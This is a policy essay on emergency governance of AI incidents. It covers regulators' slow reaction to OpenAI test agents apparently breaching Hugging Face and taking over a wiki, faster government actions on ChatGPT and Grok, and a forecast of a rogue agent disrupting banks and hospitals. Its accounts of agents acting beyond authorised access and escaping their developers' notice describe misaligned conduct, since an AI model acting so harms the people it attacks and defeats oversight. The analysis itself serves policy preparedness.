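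One reason for caution is that the Commission might lose in court, because the AI Act exempts most research and testing before release. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks OpenAI probably did not have to report the breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe. This strengthens the case that OpenAI had to report the breach, though OpenAI attributes most of the break-in to the unreleased model.

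The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested another route, treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. By early September, lawmakers and legal experts were discussing whether to change the Act so that it clearly covers models in testing, according to MLex (2026).

A court could also act before the Commission does. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lawsuit that seeks to hold OpenAI responsible for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

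### Who noticed, and who moved first

| Interval | Hugging Face breach | German-language wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the incident to OpenAI's public confirmation | 10 days | 97 to 127 days |
| OpenAI's awareness to its public confirmation | 1 day | "Weeks" |
| OpenAI's awareness to its notice to the Commission | About 1 day at most | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI's public confirmation to the Commission's first known formal questions about it | About 80 days | None announced |

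For the Hugging Face incident, the table counts OpenAI as aware from 20 July, although one OpenAI team had seen warning signs in May. The wiki figure is a range because only the month the takeover began is public.

No public authority detected either incident. This is unsurprising for the Hugging Face incident, where the evidence was on private servers. Missing the wiki incident is more awkward for regulators, because the agents were posting on a website that outsiders could find. An official at the AI Office might have come across the posts, as the researchers did, if anyone there had been assigned to monitor frontier AI.

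Officials then depended on OpenAI to explain what had happened, though there were some outside checks. Hugging Face investigated its side of the breach, and the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its findings. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's report. But the investigators' work inside OpenAI depended on access the company chose to give, and if OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face might still not know who attacked it.

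Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within 11 days, while the Commission took about 80 days to send OpenAI formal questions about the breach. Comparing only their speed makes Congress's response look stronger than it was, because any member can introduce a bill before the facts are clear, and this one is still not binding. A formal request from the Commission requires an answer and can lead to a fine.

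Still, a lack of legal powers explains only 12 of the 80 days. The other 68 are harder to excuse, particularly because the Commission was still trying to find out in October whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU, which it would need to know on the first day of an acute incident.

By the time OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, however, Hugging Face had contained it, OpenAI was shutting down the test runs, and the known damage was limited. The Commission could therefore begin with informal questions. It would probably have moved much faster if the agents had still been active in a hospital. OpenAI also cooperated, so no official had to test whether a court would uphold a shutdown order or whether a reluctant company would obey one. Neither case therefore shows how a regulator would handle a company that refused.

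The delays before 21 July are more relevant to a more serious incident, because they arose before any official had to choose a response. Victims would probably notice worse harm sooner, but they might not learn any faster whose agent was causing it. Hugging Face knew far more about AI than most hospitals or power companies do, and it still needed OpenAI to tell it whose agent was responsible.

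## How did governments respond to other AI alarms?

Other authorities have moved much faster than the Commission did after the Hugging Face breach. Italy's data-protection authority stopped ChatGPT in ten days in 2023, and in January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok while the Commission was still securing documents. In three other cases from 2026, companies and software developers made the first decisions, and governments then followed them or asked for measures they had no obvious power to order.

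### Italy stops ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives national authorities this power. The Garante's president signed the order alone because it was urgent, leaving the board to confirm it later.

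The Garante objected to much more than the leak. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, told people too little about this, and did not check users' ages. None of these problems was new in March, so the leak seems to have triggered the order without being the main reason for it.

OpenAI could not run the service without processing users' data, so it blocked visitors from Italy within about a day. On 11 April the Garante listed the changes it required, including clearer notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, about four weeks after the order.

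The legal dispute lasted much longer than the emergency measure. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, almost three years after the measure ended.

The Garante could act alone partly because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so every national authority was free to deal with it. In February 2024 OpenAI's Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users, and the Irish authority became the lead regulator. Other authorities can still take urgent measures on their own territory, but these can normally last no more than three months.

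The Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, but it had less effect. DeepSeek told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still reach its website.

### Grok: a block in Jakarta, a file in Brussels

In the last days of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

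Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. Both used existing rules on online content, which let officials cut off a service without going to court first. Users could easily get round the blocks with a virtual private network, which hides their location. The blocks were also easy to reverse. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised safeguards.

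The Commission took its first step before either country. On 8 January it ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. On 26 January it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed the tool's risks. These steps help prove a breach later, but they do not stop anyone from making images. The Act also lets the Commission order interim measures if users face serious harm, but the Commission did not use that power in January.

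The law explains part of the difference. An Indonesian official only had to find that Grok was producing forbidden images, whereas the Commission had to examine how a company had managed a risk. Politics probably mattered as well. The Commission had fined X €120 million in early December, and later that month the US government imposed an entry ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. Switching off part of an American platform a few weeks later would have escalated the dispute.

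X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. British and Californian authorities were also opening investigations that week, so it is unclear which government prompted the changes. The EU wrote a permanent rule after the emergency had passed, as it had with masks and gas. In July, the Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that make such images without consent, with effect from December 2026.

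### Who got to use Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model was skilled at hacking. The company gave it to selected organisations, mostly American, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. No law required the restriction, and Anthropic chose the recipients.

The research group Epoch AI later concluded that the concern was partly justified. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, it found that Mythos' ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

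Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined Mythos and published results the same month. The AI Office was still struggling to get access months later, and the Commission promised a "blueprint for structured access" as part of an action plan on AI and cybersecurity, according to The Next Web.

Neither Britain nor the EU could have forced Anthropic to hand over the model in April. The British institute had tested earlier Anthropic models and had staff the company knew, which probably mattered more than any legal power would have.

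Anthropic's restriction lasted about nine weeks. On 9 June the company launched Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. Three days later the US export order made it withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company can impose or drop its own restriction overnight, without a hearing or a vote, and a government it leaves out has nowhere to appeal.

### The PHP emergency

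In October 2026 the alarm concerned old bugs in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers found several bugs in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, so the bugs went unfixed. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, with help from AI, built working attacks that could let an outsider run commands on a website's server without logging in.

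Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the developers privately prepared a fix. Everyone had to keep quiet until website owners could install the fix. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes how leaked details and a broken embargo turned a routine update into a rushed one.

The developers released the repair on 21 October. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) documents that in the preceding hours, people outside the project circulated settings that might reduce the danger, while a PHP developer warned that only an update would remove it. Many site owners went offline and waited. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access. Nobody had to order them to, because each owner controlled the machines at risk and bore most of the losses from switching them off.

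*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first known attempt to exploit the PHP flaws to 17 October, four days before the patch, and reports mass activity soon after it. Amazon caught that first attempt on a decoy server. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had confirmed successful attacks by 27 October. At one European government body, attackers reached password data and the secrets used for its two-step logins, and there were signs that they were using AI agents (*PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity*, The Hacker News, 2026).

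But the expected wave of break-ins did not come. By December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of attacks does not settle the question, because successful precautions would also have produced it. Given that uncertainty, a few hours offline was a small loss for a news site to accept, but the same outage would have been much more harmful for a hospital's booking system.

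The fix was only partly effective. Many servers still run PHP versions too old to receive it, and on 23 November *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw that reopened the same route of attack.

### A secret about encryption

In July 2026, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find two weaknesses in cryptography and published them. One affected HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other affected a shortened version of AES, the most common cipher of its kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither finding affected any system in use.

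The later findings did affect cryptography in use, and the companies handled them very differently from the earlier ones. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the dates of discovery.

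The US government seems to have acted weeks before the public heard anything. A Reuters report, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service. Anthropic's pause reportedly began in October and Google's in November. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputes this account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions.

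The public part took less than a week and went badly. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published separate research on a theoretical attack against the newest encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. On Wednesday, the NSA (2026) advised operators of classified systems to move faster to those same standards, and mentioned unspecified discoveries by AI companies. The NSA and two other agencies added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies endorsed the advice that day (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

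Many people confused the new encryption threat with Anthropic's research. On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had to explain that the two were unrelated (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. By Saturday an American official had told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026, *The world is not ending*) that people did not need to hoard food.

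In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) blames much of the confusion on which agency was speaking. He observes that NIST, which is responsible for civilian encryption standards, issued one short statement that named no algorithm. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust because it also breaks codes. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government and independent cryptographers to receive briefings that they are allowed to discuss.

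Secrecy had limited success here, although there is a good argument for it, since naming a weak algorithm tells attackers where to look. Within two days, one expert had inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might lie in a widely used family of elliptic curves, and another had heard the same from a source. Attackers could read both experts' posts, while ordinary system owners still had no official answer.

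The US government decided what other governments learned about the discovery. Whitehouse said Britain had heard of it from its US partner through classified channels, and when asked who had made it, he referred the question to the NSA. Britain kept its existing timetable, which requires the most important systems to switch by the end of 2030, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch theirs in the first half of 2027. The companies' statement doesn't mention a report to any European authority. The AI Act probably did not require one, since the discovery has not harmed anybody yet.

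The temporary pause may also become entrenched. According to Reuters, the NSA has proposed that people in the AI industry hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and that the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Soghoian objects that foreign companies would do the research instead. An unnamed source said some cryptographers from outside the United States might lose access to their own work. If Kreuder-Sonnen's theory is right, such identifiable losers would give opponents their best chance of a rollback.

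### What made the fast responses fast

| Alarm | Who acted first | Legal basis | Speed | What became of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Italy's Garante | GDPR | 10 days after the leak | Ended after four weeks |
| Grok, 2026 | Indonesia, then Malaysia, among governments that blocked it | National rules on online content | About two weeks | Ended within about three weeks |
| Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic | None needed | Before any public release | Wider access after nine weeks |
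| PHP, 2026 | PHP developers and website owners | None needed | Repair four days after the first known attack | A related flaw appeared a month later |
| Encryption, 2026 | The AI companies and the NSA | None made public | Undisclosed | Pause reportedly still in force in early December |

An existing legal power clearly helped in Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia, where officials did not have to stretch a law or wait for a new one. Yet the Commission also had legal powers over X, and it was the only authority competent to enforce the platform's duties to manage such risks. The Grok case is the best comparison of the five because governments were responding to the same company and the same tool in the same weeks. It suggests that legal power and clear responsibility are not enough to produce a quick order if the authority first needs a large file of evidence or fears the political consequences.

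Technical relationships like the one that got Britain early access to Mythos also let Calif warn the PHP developers and let the AI companies warn the NSA. But these relationships exclude people, and they fail when someone leaks information, as happened with PHP.

Cooperation by the company is harder to assess. OpenAI changed its service within weeks in 2023 and DeepSeek apparently did not, but DeepSeek had less business in Italy to protect. In the Italian ChatGPT case, a legal power, an authority able to decide alone and a company willing to comply were all present, so we cannot tell which mattered most. Five cases are too few to rank these conditions. The sample is also skewed towards alarms that became public, so it would miss a case in which an official quietly persuaded a developer to withdraw a feature.

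The disruption a measure would cause may explain the speed of the response just as well as any of these conditions. Italians could manage without ChatGPT for a month, and few Indonesians needed Grok. No government considered switching off the weakened encryption, because banks, phones and hospitals depend on it constantly, and replacing it will take years.

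## How would a graver AI incident probably unfold?

No AI case so far has required officials to act while an agent was still doing serious harm and nobody knew whose it was. A forecast of such a case therefore has to rest on weaker evidence from the EU's older crises, exercises in which officials simulated an AI emergency, and the smaller incidents of recent years.

### How far the European comparison holds

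An AI incident would most resemble past EU emergencies in its divided authority. In 2010, finance ministers could not agree on a fund until they settled who would control the money. In 2015, the Council could outvote Hungary but could not make it take in refugees. In an AI incident, decisions would be spread across even more bodies, including companies.

Officials would be less short of suitable powers than the euro countries were in 2010, when they had to create a rescue fund. In 2026 the Commission, national cybersecurity authorities and the US Commerce Department can all order useful measures, provided they know which company or product to name. Officials would therefore be more likely to stretch an existing power, as the Council has done with Article 122, than to create a new institution.

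In both kinds of crisis, governments depend on whoever has the capacity to act, but the comparison can mislead because an AI developer is unlike the ECB. The ECB was a European public body whose own future depended on the euro, and it could create as much money as it needed. An AI developer is a private company, usually American, that may have caused the harm and may face lawsuits over anything it admits. Governments cannot easily do the developer's work themselves. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), notes that in 2023 Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI institute, less than major laboratories spend in a week. If the agent runs on a model that anyone can download, governments have no company to depend on as they depended on the ECB.

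Leaders also have to act before they agree on the facts, though fewer facts were missing in 2010. Everyone knew which government owed the money, and they argued about what to do. With an AI agent, officials may not know who launched it or whether anyone meant it to do harm. According to LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all announced, within a few weeks of each other in 2026, serious failures to contain agents. An official trying to trace a runaway agent at that time would have had to check with at least four organizations, including one government body.

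The EU's fastest binding measures took seven or eight days from the alarm, but an AI agent can spread through a network in hours.

Promises would also do less to contain an AI incident than they did in the euro crisis. The ECB's 2012 promise worked because much of the danger lay in investors' expectations. Investors were selling Spanish and Italian bonds partly because they feared others would sell, so a believable promise to buy removed a reason to sell. But a minister's announcement won't stop software from deleting hospital records. A promise can still calm frightened people, which matters if the agent attacks banks.

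### What officials did in exercises

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila ran three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model funded by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival model appeared with the same abilities, few safeguards and openly available weights, so pressuring a single developer would no longer work.

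The players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis when they could have been responding to it. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and they were reluctant to act against a company the state had backed. International negotiations were too slow to help.

A severity scale might shorten the first debate, but only if its top level is rarely used. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has a severity scale, and POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 204 of the 429 incidents in the centre's 2025 review counted as "nationally significant". When almost half of all incidents get that label, a minister has little reason to put other work aside for one of them.

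RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise comes closest to the case of an agent of unknown origin. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs in which players spent two hours as the US president's senior security advisers. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in game time, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

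The players' preferred response depended mostly on whom they suspected, and the options were incompatible. If they suspected China, they wanted to head off a Chinese move around Taiwan, but if they suspected escaped AI agents, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They found some steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In every run, they doubted that the government could shut down the affected systems on a large scale. Fear of further attacks made them more willing to take drastic preventive action, even if it was disruptive.

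Other exercises have produced similar arguments. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the same RAND series, describes ten runs, with 119 participants, of an exercise about a virus designed with AI. A central question was whether to restrict the AI models or go after the people who might misuse them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation that combined a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory with signs of foreign interference.

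These findings deserve moderate weight. Of the 50 players in the Robot Insurgency runs, 33 were analysts rather than current or former officials, and RAND lists nobody from an AI company. AI companies did take part in a four-hour exercise held by the US cybersecurity agency CISA in June 2024. But according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), the agency kept the scenario secret, so outsiders can learn little from the exercise.

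A bigger problem is that in both FlowGPT and Robot Insurgency the threat was real and got worse in the second round, so holding back could only look like a mistake. Players who ordered a shutdown also didn't have to answer to the people it affected, such as a hospital director. Real officials would probably hesitate more. The finding that attribution is difficult is better supported, because it recurred in all four runs and investigators had the same difficulty after the Hugging Face breach.

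### What governments have prepared

The most detailed criticism of a single country's readiness concerns Britain. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published a report with 34 proposals for the government's planned AI bill. They include powers to demand information from AI companies and to restrict access to their models in an emergency. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that ministers might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything".

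Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary, quotes the centre as saying that the government lacks "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". This is too strong if it refers to British territory, because the Civil Contingencies Act would let ministers order data centres there to disconnect a system. The centre has a better case on information, because ministers cannot draft a sensible order without knowing which model is involved, and most of the relevant companies are abroad.

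Official British planning has treated AI mainly as a slow problem. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the National Risk Register lists AI as a "chronic" risk. That category suits gradual harms such as job losses better than sudden ones such as an uncontrolled agent in a hospital network. The technology department has a separate register that does include loss of control. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?*, published in November 2026, finds that British plans mostly assume one emergency at a time. Such plans would not cover an agent that disrupted payments and hospitals on the same morning. The government has asked for views on a review of the Civil Contingencies Act (UK Government, 2026), so some of this may change.

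Other governments are hardly better prepared. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, points out that reporting an incident differs from responding to one, and that the US has no federal plan for a system that becomes dangerously capable. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), published five days before the Hugging Face breach, urged the EU to develop a strategy for monitoring AI agents in real time.

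### Payments and hospitals: the first 72 hours

Suppose that at 6 a.m. on a Thursday, card payments begin to fail at banks in Germany and Spain, while hospitals in France, Poland and Britain lose access to patient records. An AI agent is causing both problems, using stolen accounts and rented servers in several countries. Unlike in the earlier hospital example, no contract can be used to trace the developer.

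The probabilities below are rough judgements based on a handful of precedents, and someone else working from the same evidence could reasonably put most of them ten or twenty percentage points higher or lower.

| By | Forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday noon | Some hospitals or banks switch off systems that still work | 90% |
| Thursday night | Central banks promise to lend to banks that run short of money | 90% |
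| Thursday night | At least one government blocks an AI or cloud service on suspicion | 50% |
| Sunday, 6 a.m. | Authorities know whose agent it is | 30% |
| Sunday, 6 a.m. | Private companies or researchers have done more than any authority to slow the agent | 75% |
| Sunday, 6 a.m. | The EU has adopted a binding measure against it | 10% |
| Two weeks | The Council has adopted an emergency regulation, if the agent is still active | 50% |
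| Three months | The Commission has proposed a new law | 80% |
| Three months | Governments have concluded a binding global agreement | Under 5% |
| Three months | An emergency measure is still in force although the agent is gone | 60% |

Technicians would probably act first, without knowing that AI was involved. They would see an outage or an ordinary attack, and some would unplug whatever they could. The precedent is the WannaCry ransomware, which infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. According to Chatham House, some English hospital trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. Specific advice in the first few hours could prevent some of these shutdowns. Players in the European exercises also found practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings.

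Banks would get better help than hospitals. The ECB and the national central banks run the systems banks use to settle payments with one another, and they can lend to a bank that runs short. A promise to do so could stop depositors from emptying their accounts, just as the ECB's 2012 promise reassured investors, but it would not get broken card terminals working again. This forecast would fail mainly if the agent had got into the central banks' own systems. Hospitals have no institution with comparable reserves behind them, and would be working on paper by the afternoon.

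Governments would act separately at first, as they did with masks and borders in 2020. One of them might well block a popular AI agent or a cloud provider's addresses by Thursday night. Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia have shown that a single authority can do this quickly. The chance is no higher than even because officials would have to guess what to block, whereas ChatGPT and Grok were obvious targets. The chance would fall further if officials suspected a foreign state, because intelligence agencies would then take over and might prefer to watch the agent quietly for a while.

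By Friday, investigators would probably know that an AI agent was involved and be trying to find out whose it was. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face breach four to seven days after Hugging Face detected it. With patients in danger, governments would phone every large developer at once, which should help identify the agent sooner. But a developer's denial would prove little, given that OpenAI failed to notice its own agents for weeks. If the agent ran on a downloaded model, the model's developer would have no records to search.

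Meanwhile, ministers would have to make decisions based on suspicion, as RAND's players did. Those who suspected Russia would want secrecy and a NATO meeting, while those who suspected an American laboratory would want to call its engineers. They would probably agree on the few steps that suit both theories and postpone the rest.

The EU's crisis response would be running by Friday, but a binding order would need a named company or at least a legal basis that enough governments accept. The Commission could move faster if a developer came forward, although by then the developer itself would probably have stopped the agent.

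Cloud companies would do most of the work of stopping the agent, since they can suspend the rented servers and stolen accounts one by one. OpenAI carried out the shutdown in July, and a security researcher stopped the spread of WannaCry by buying a domain name. A public authority would have to do more if the agent ran mainly on hijacked machines, or if a cloud company refused to cut off customers it could not tell apart from the agent. The US government could also order an American company to act, and European ministers might then learn of it from the news.

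Over the weekend, EU leaders would treat the opening of banks on Monday as a deadline, much as finance ministers treated the opening of Asian markets in May 2010. They would most likely issue a joint statement that did not name a culprit.

### The following three months

If the agent was still active after a week, the Council could well adopt an emergency regulation, since it took eight to ten days to adopt its first binding measures in the refugee crises of 2015 and 2022. The regulation might require cloud companies to keep their records and disconnect listed accounts. If companies had already stopped the agent, the chance of a regulation would drop to perhaps one in six. The Commission was slow to ask questions after the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that urgency fades quickly once the damage has ended.

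The aftermath of a graver AI incident would depend partly on whether governments agreed on its cause. Chatham House compares three earlier shocks and finds that they made reform possible until attention moved on and old interests regrouped. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments tightened bank rules and created the Financial Stability Board. They could do so because central banks and finance ministries already existed, experts understood how the panic had spread, and every large economy was suffering. WannaCry led Britain to centralise its response to cyberattacks but changed little internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction. Covid-19 did far more harm than either, yet produced only weak international rules, partly because governments fought over the virus's origin and blamed one another.

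By these standards, the hypothetical incident seems likely to prompt reform in Europe but not worldwide. Banking and cybersecurity have experienced authorities, and the harm would be easy to see. But the harm would fall mainly on Europe, while the suspected developer might be American or Chinese. A dispute over the agent's origin could then follow the same course as the dispute over the virus's origin. Chatham House recommends joint investigations by allied experts for this reason, though it accepts that no finding will convince everyone.

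The condition that harm must fall on all major powers alike may be too strict, since a shared fear of the next incident might be enough. The same paper credits Chernobyl with producing nuclear safety treaties, though the disaster did not hurt all the major powers equally. The euro crisis, which grew out of the financial crisis, divided lenders from borrowers and still produced a permanent fund.

The European Commission would almost certainly propose new rules within three months, because members of Congress introduced a bill soon after OpenAI's disclosure and the Commission would be under much greater pressure. Adopting the rules would take far longer. The obvious venue for a wider agreement would be the G20, the group of large economies, which gained its present role in the financial crisis. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, sees Britain's presidency of the group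 as a chance to secure global guardrails, but only if the United States and China take part. Their cooperation would be harder to secure if each blamed the other for the incident.

### Errors in the other direction

The forecast so far mostly describes governments that act too slowly, but they could also overreact, most likely by blocking the wrong system. If a government cut off a widely used AI agent on Thursday night, hospitals unconnected to the incident might lose the software that assigns their beds. Officials would have little time to consult others, and the Commission's mistake over the Irish border in 2021 shows that they can overlook consequences even on an ordinary Friday. RAND's finding about the fear of further attacks suggests that the risk of overreaction would grow after a second wave of failures.

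The alarm could also be false. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world, with no attacker and no AI agent involved. The invented case would look much the same for the first few hours. A minister who blamed AI that morning would have to withdraw the claim by evening, and would probably wait longer for proof the next time. An agency can limit this damage by describing the failure and the precautions without naming a cause.

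Which measures would outlast the incident is harder to predict, because the evidence from AI cases is mixed. Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks within weeks, and the US government withdrew its export order after 18 days. Each measure had taken a familiar product away from ordinary users, and a company was working to restore access. A duty on cloud companies to keep extra records and report unusual customers would have no such opponents, because it would cost each company little and most users wouldn't notice it. If Kreuder-Sonnen is right about entrenchment, this kind of measure would remain in force long after the hospitals had recovered their records.

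## Should emergency powers be written in advance?

Lawmakers can write emergency powers before a crisis, or let leaders improvise and judge them afterwards. They can also try to make ordinary institutions strong enough to handle emergencies. Each option has serious defenders, though most were thinking of terrorism, debt or disease rather than AI.

### Kreuder-Sonnen's emergency constitution

Kreuder-Sonnen assumes that emergency rule will happen whether or not the law provides for it, because any governing body can meet a threat that its normal procedures cannot handle. Without rules, leaders give themselves the powers they want, and strong states can impose terms on weak ones, as happened through the Troika. Judges must then either strike a measure down, which may worsen the crisis, or uphold it, which turns an exception into permanent law. In his chapter of the volume by Kreuder-Sonnen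 and colleagues, he concludes that written rules would do less damage to democracy than having none.

He proposes an emergency constitution, a set of treaty rules on how the EU governs in a crisis. Its first principle is that whoever declares the emergency must not receive the powers.

| Who receives the powers | Who declares the emergency | Who renews or ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, ECB or an EU agency | Council, by qualified majority | Parliament |
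| Council, or a group of its ministers | Parliament, by qualified majority | Parliament |

The Council would normally make the declaration because it can draw on what 27 governments know and can probably move faster than the Parliament. The required majority would let smaller states block a declaration together, but no government could do so alone. Kreuder-Sonnen would give the Parliament the power to end an emergency because the Parliament loses influence while one lasts. The Council has less reason to end one, since in past crises it often carried out its own policies through the bodies it empowered.

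The second principle is that the powers lapse unless the Parliament renews them at regular intervals, by a larger majority each time. Under the third, EU emergency measures could not suspend any right in the Charter of Fundamental Rights except free movement, and the treaties would list policy areas that remain with the member states. Finally, the Court of Justice would review every measure. He expects judges to be bolder if the limits are written down. In his view, such rules would have kept the Troika's work within EU law, so that people who lost wages or pensions could have brought rights claims against it.

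Kreuder-Sonnen doubts that the EU will write its emergency powers in advance any time soon, because doing so would need a treaty change. Governments may also prefer the current situation, because unregulated crises have let them build things that voters might have rejected in a referendum. In his original article, he says only a fundamental overhaul of the EU could solve these problems.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

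The idea of rising majorities comes from the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, his *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposed the following timetable.

| Period | Approval needed from the legislature |
|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks if the legislature is not in session | None |
| Next two to three months | Simple majority |
| Next two months | 60% |
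| Next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

A governing party can usually win a simple majority, so requiring only that may restrain it very little. Israel's parliament can renew a state of emergency indefinitely by simple majority, and when Ackerman wrote, the country had been in one since its founding. Under his timetable, just over a fifth of legislators could end an emergency after six or seven months. A president who knows they will soon need the opposition's votes also has a reason to use the powers gently from the start.

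Those votes are a weak check if the government controls the information. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, and immediate access to all documents. After the emergency, an opposition-led committee would hold a public inquiry.

Ackerman prefers this to an absolute time limit. Poland's constitution allows a state of emergency for 90 days and one extension of 60 days, after which it must end even if the danger continues. He thinks leaders are tempted to break the law when the danger outlasts the legal limit. The same objection applies to any sunset clause that cannot be renewed.

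Ackerman accepts the risk that a small minority might end a necessary state of emergency for unrelated reasons. The EU's freeze on Russian assets has the opposite design, because a minority can prolong it.

### Are the existing clauses enough?

Cinnirella argues that EU law already regulates emergency rule. *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union* reads the scattered treaty clauses together and finds most of what a national emergency constitution contains: defined situations, a body that decides, temporary measures and a court that can review them. The Charter has no clause that suspends rights in an emergency, so the EU may limit them only where the interference is proportionate. Cinnirella also argues that officials would find it harder to stretch one clause, or to keep a crisis measure after the crisis, if they treated the clauses as a system.

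The existing model lacks the separation that Kreuder-Sonnen considers most important. Under Article 122, the Council both decides that a situation calls for emergency action and adopts the measure. Cinnirella admits that the model sacrifices democratic control, but sees little danger of despotism because so many governments and institutions share power in the EU. This argument is more reassuring about the risk of dictatorship than about the risk that a majority of governments imposes its terms on a few others.

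In November 2023, the European Parliament proposed a more radical treaty amendment that would delete Article 122 and add a general emergency clause to Article 222. The Parliament and the Council could together grant the Commission "extraordinary powers" to use "all necessary instruments", and their decision would set the scope and duration of those powers. Either institution could withdraw them at any time by simple majority.

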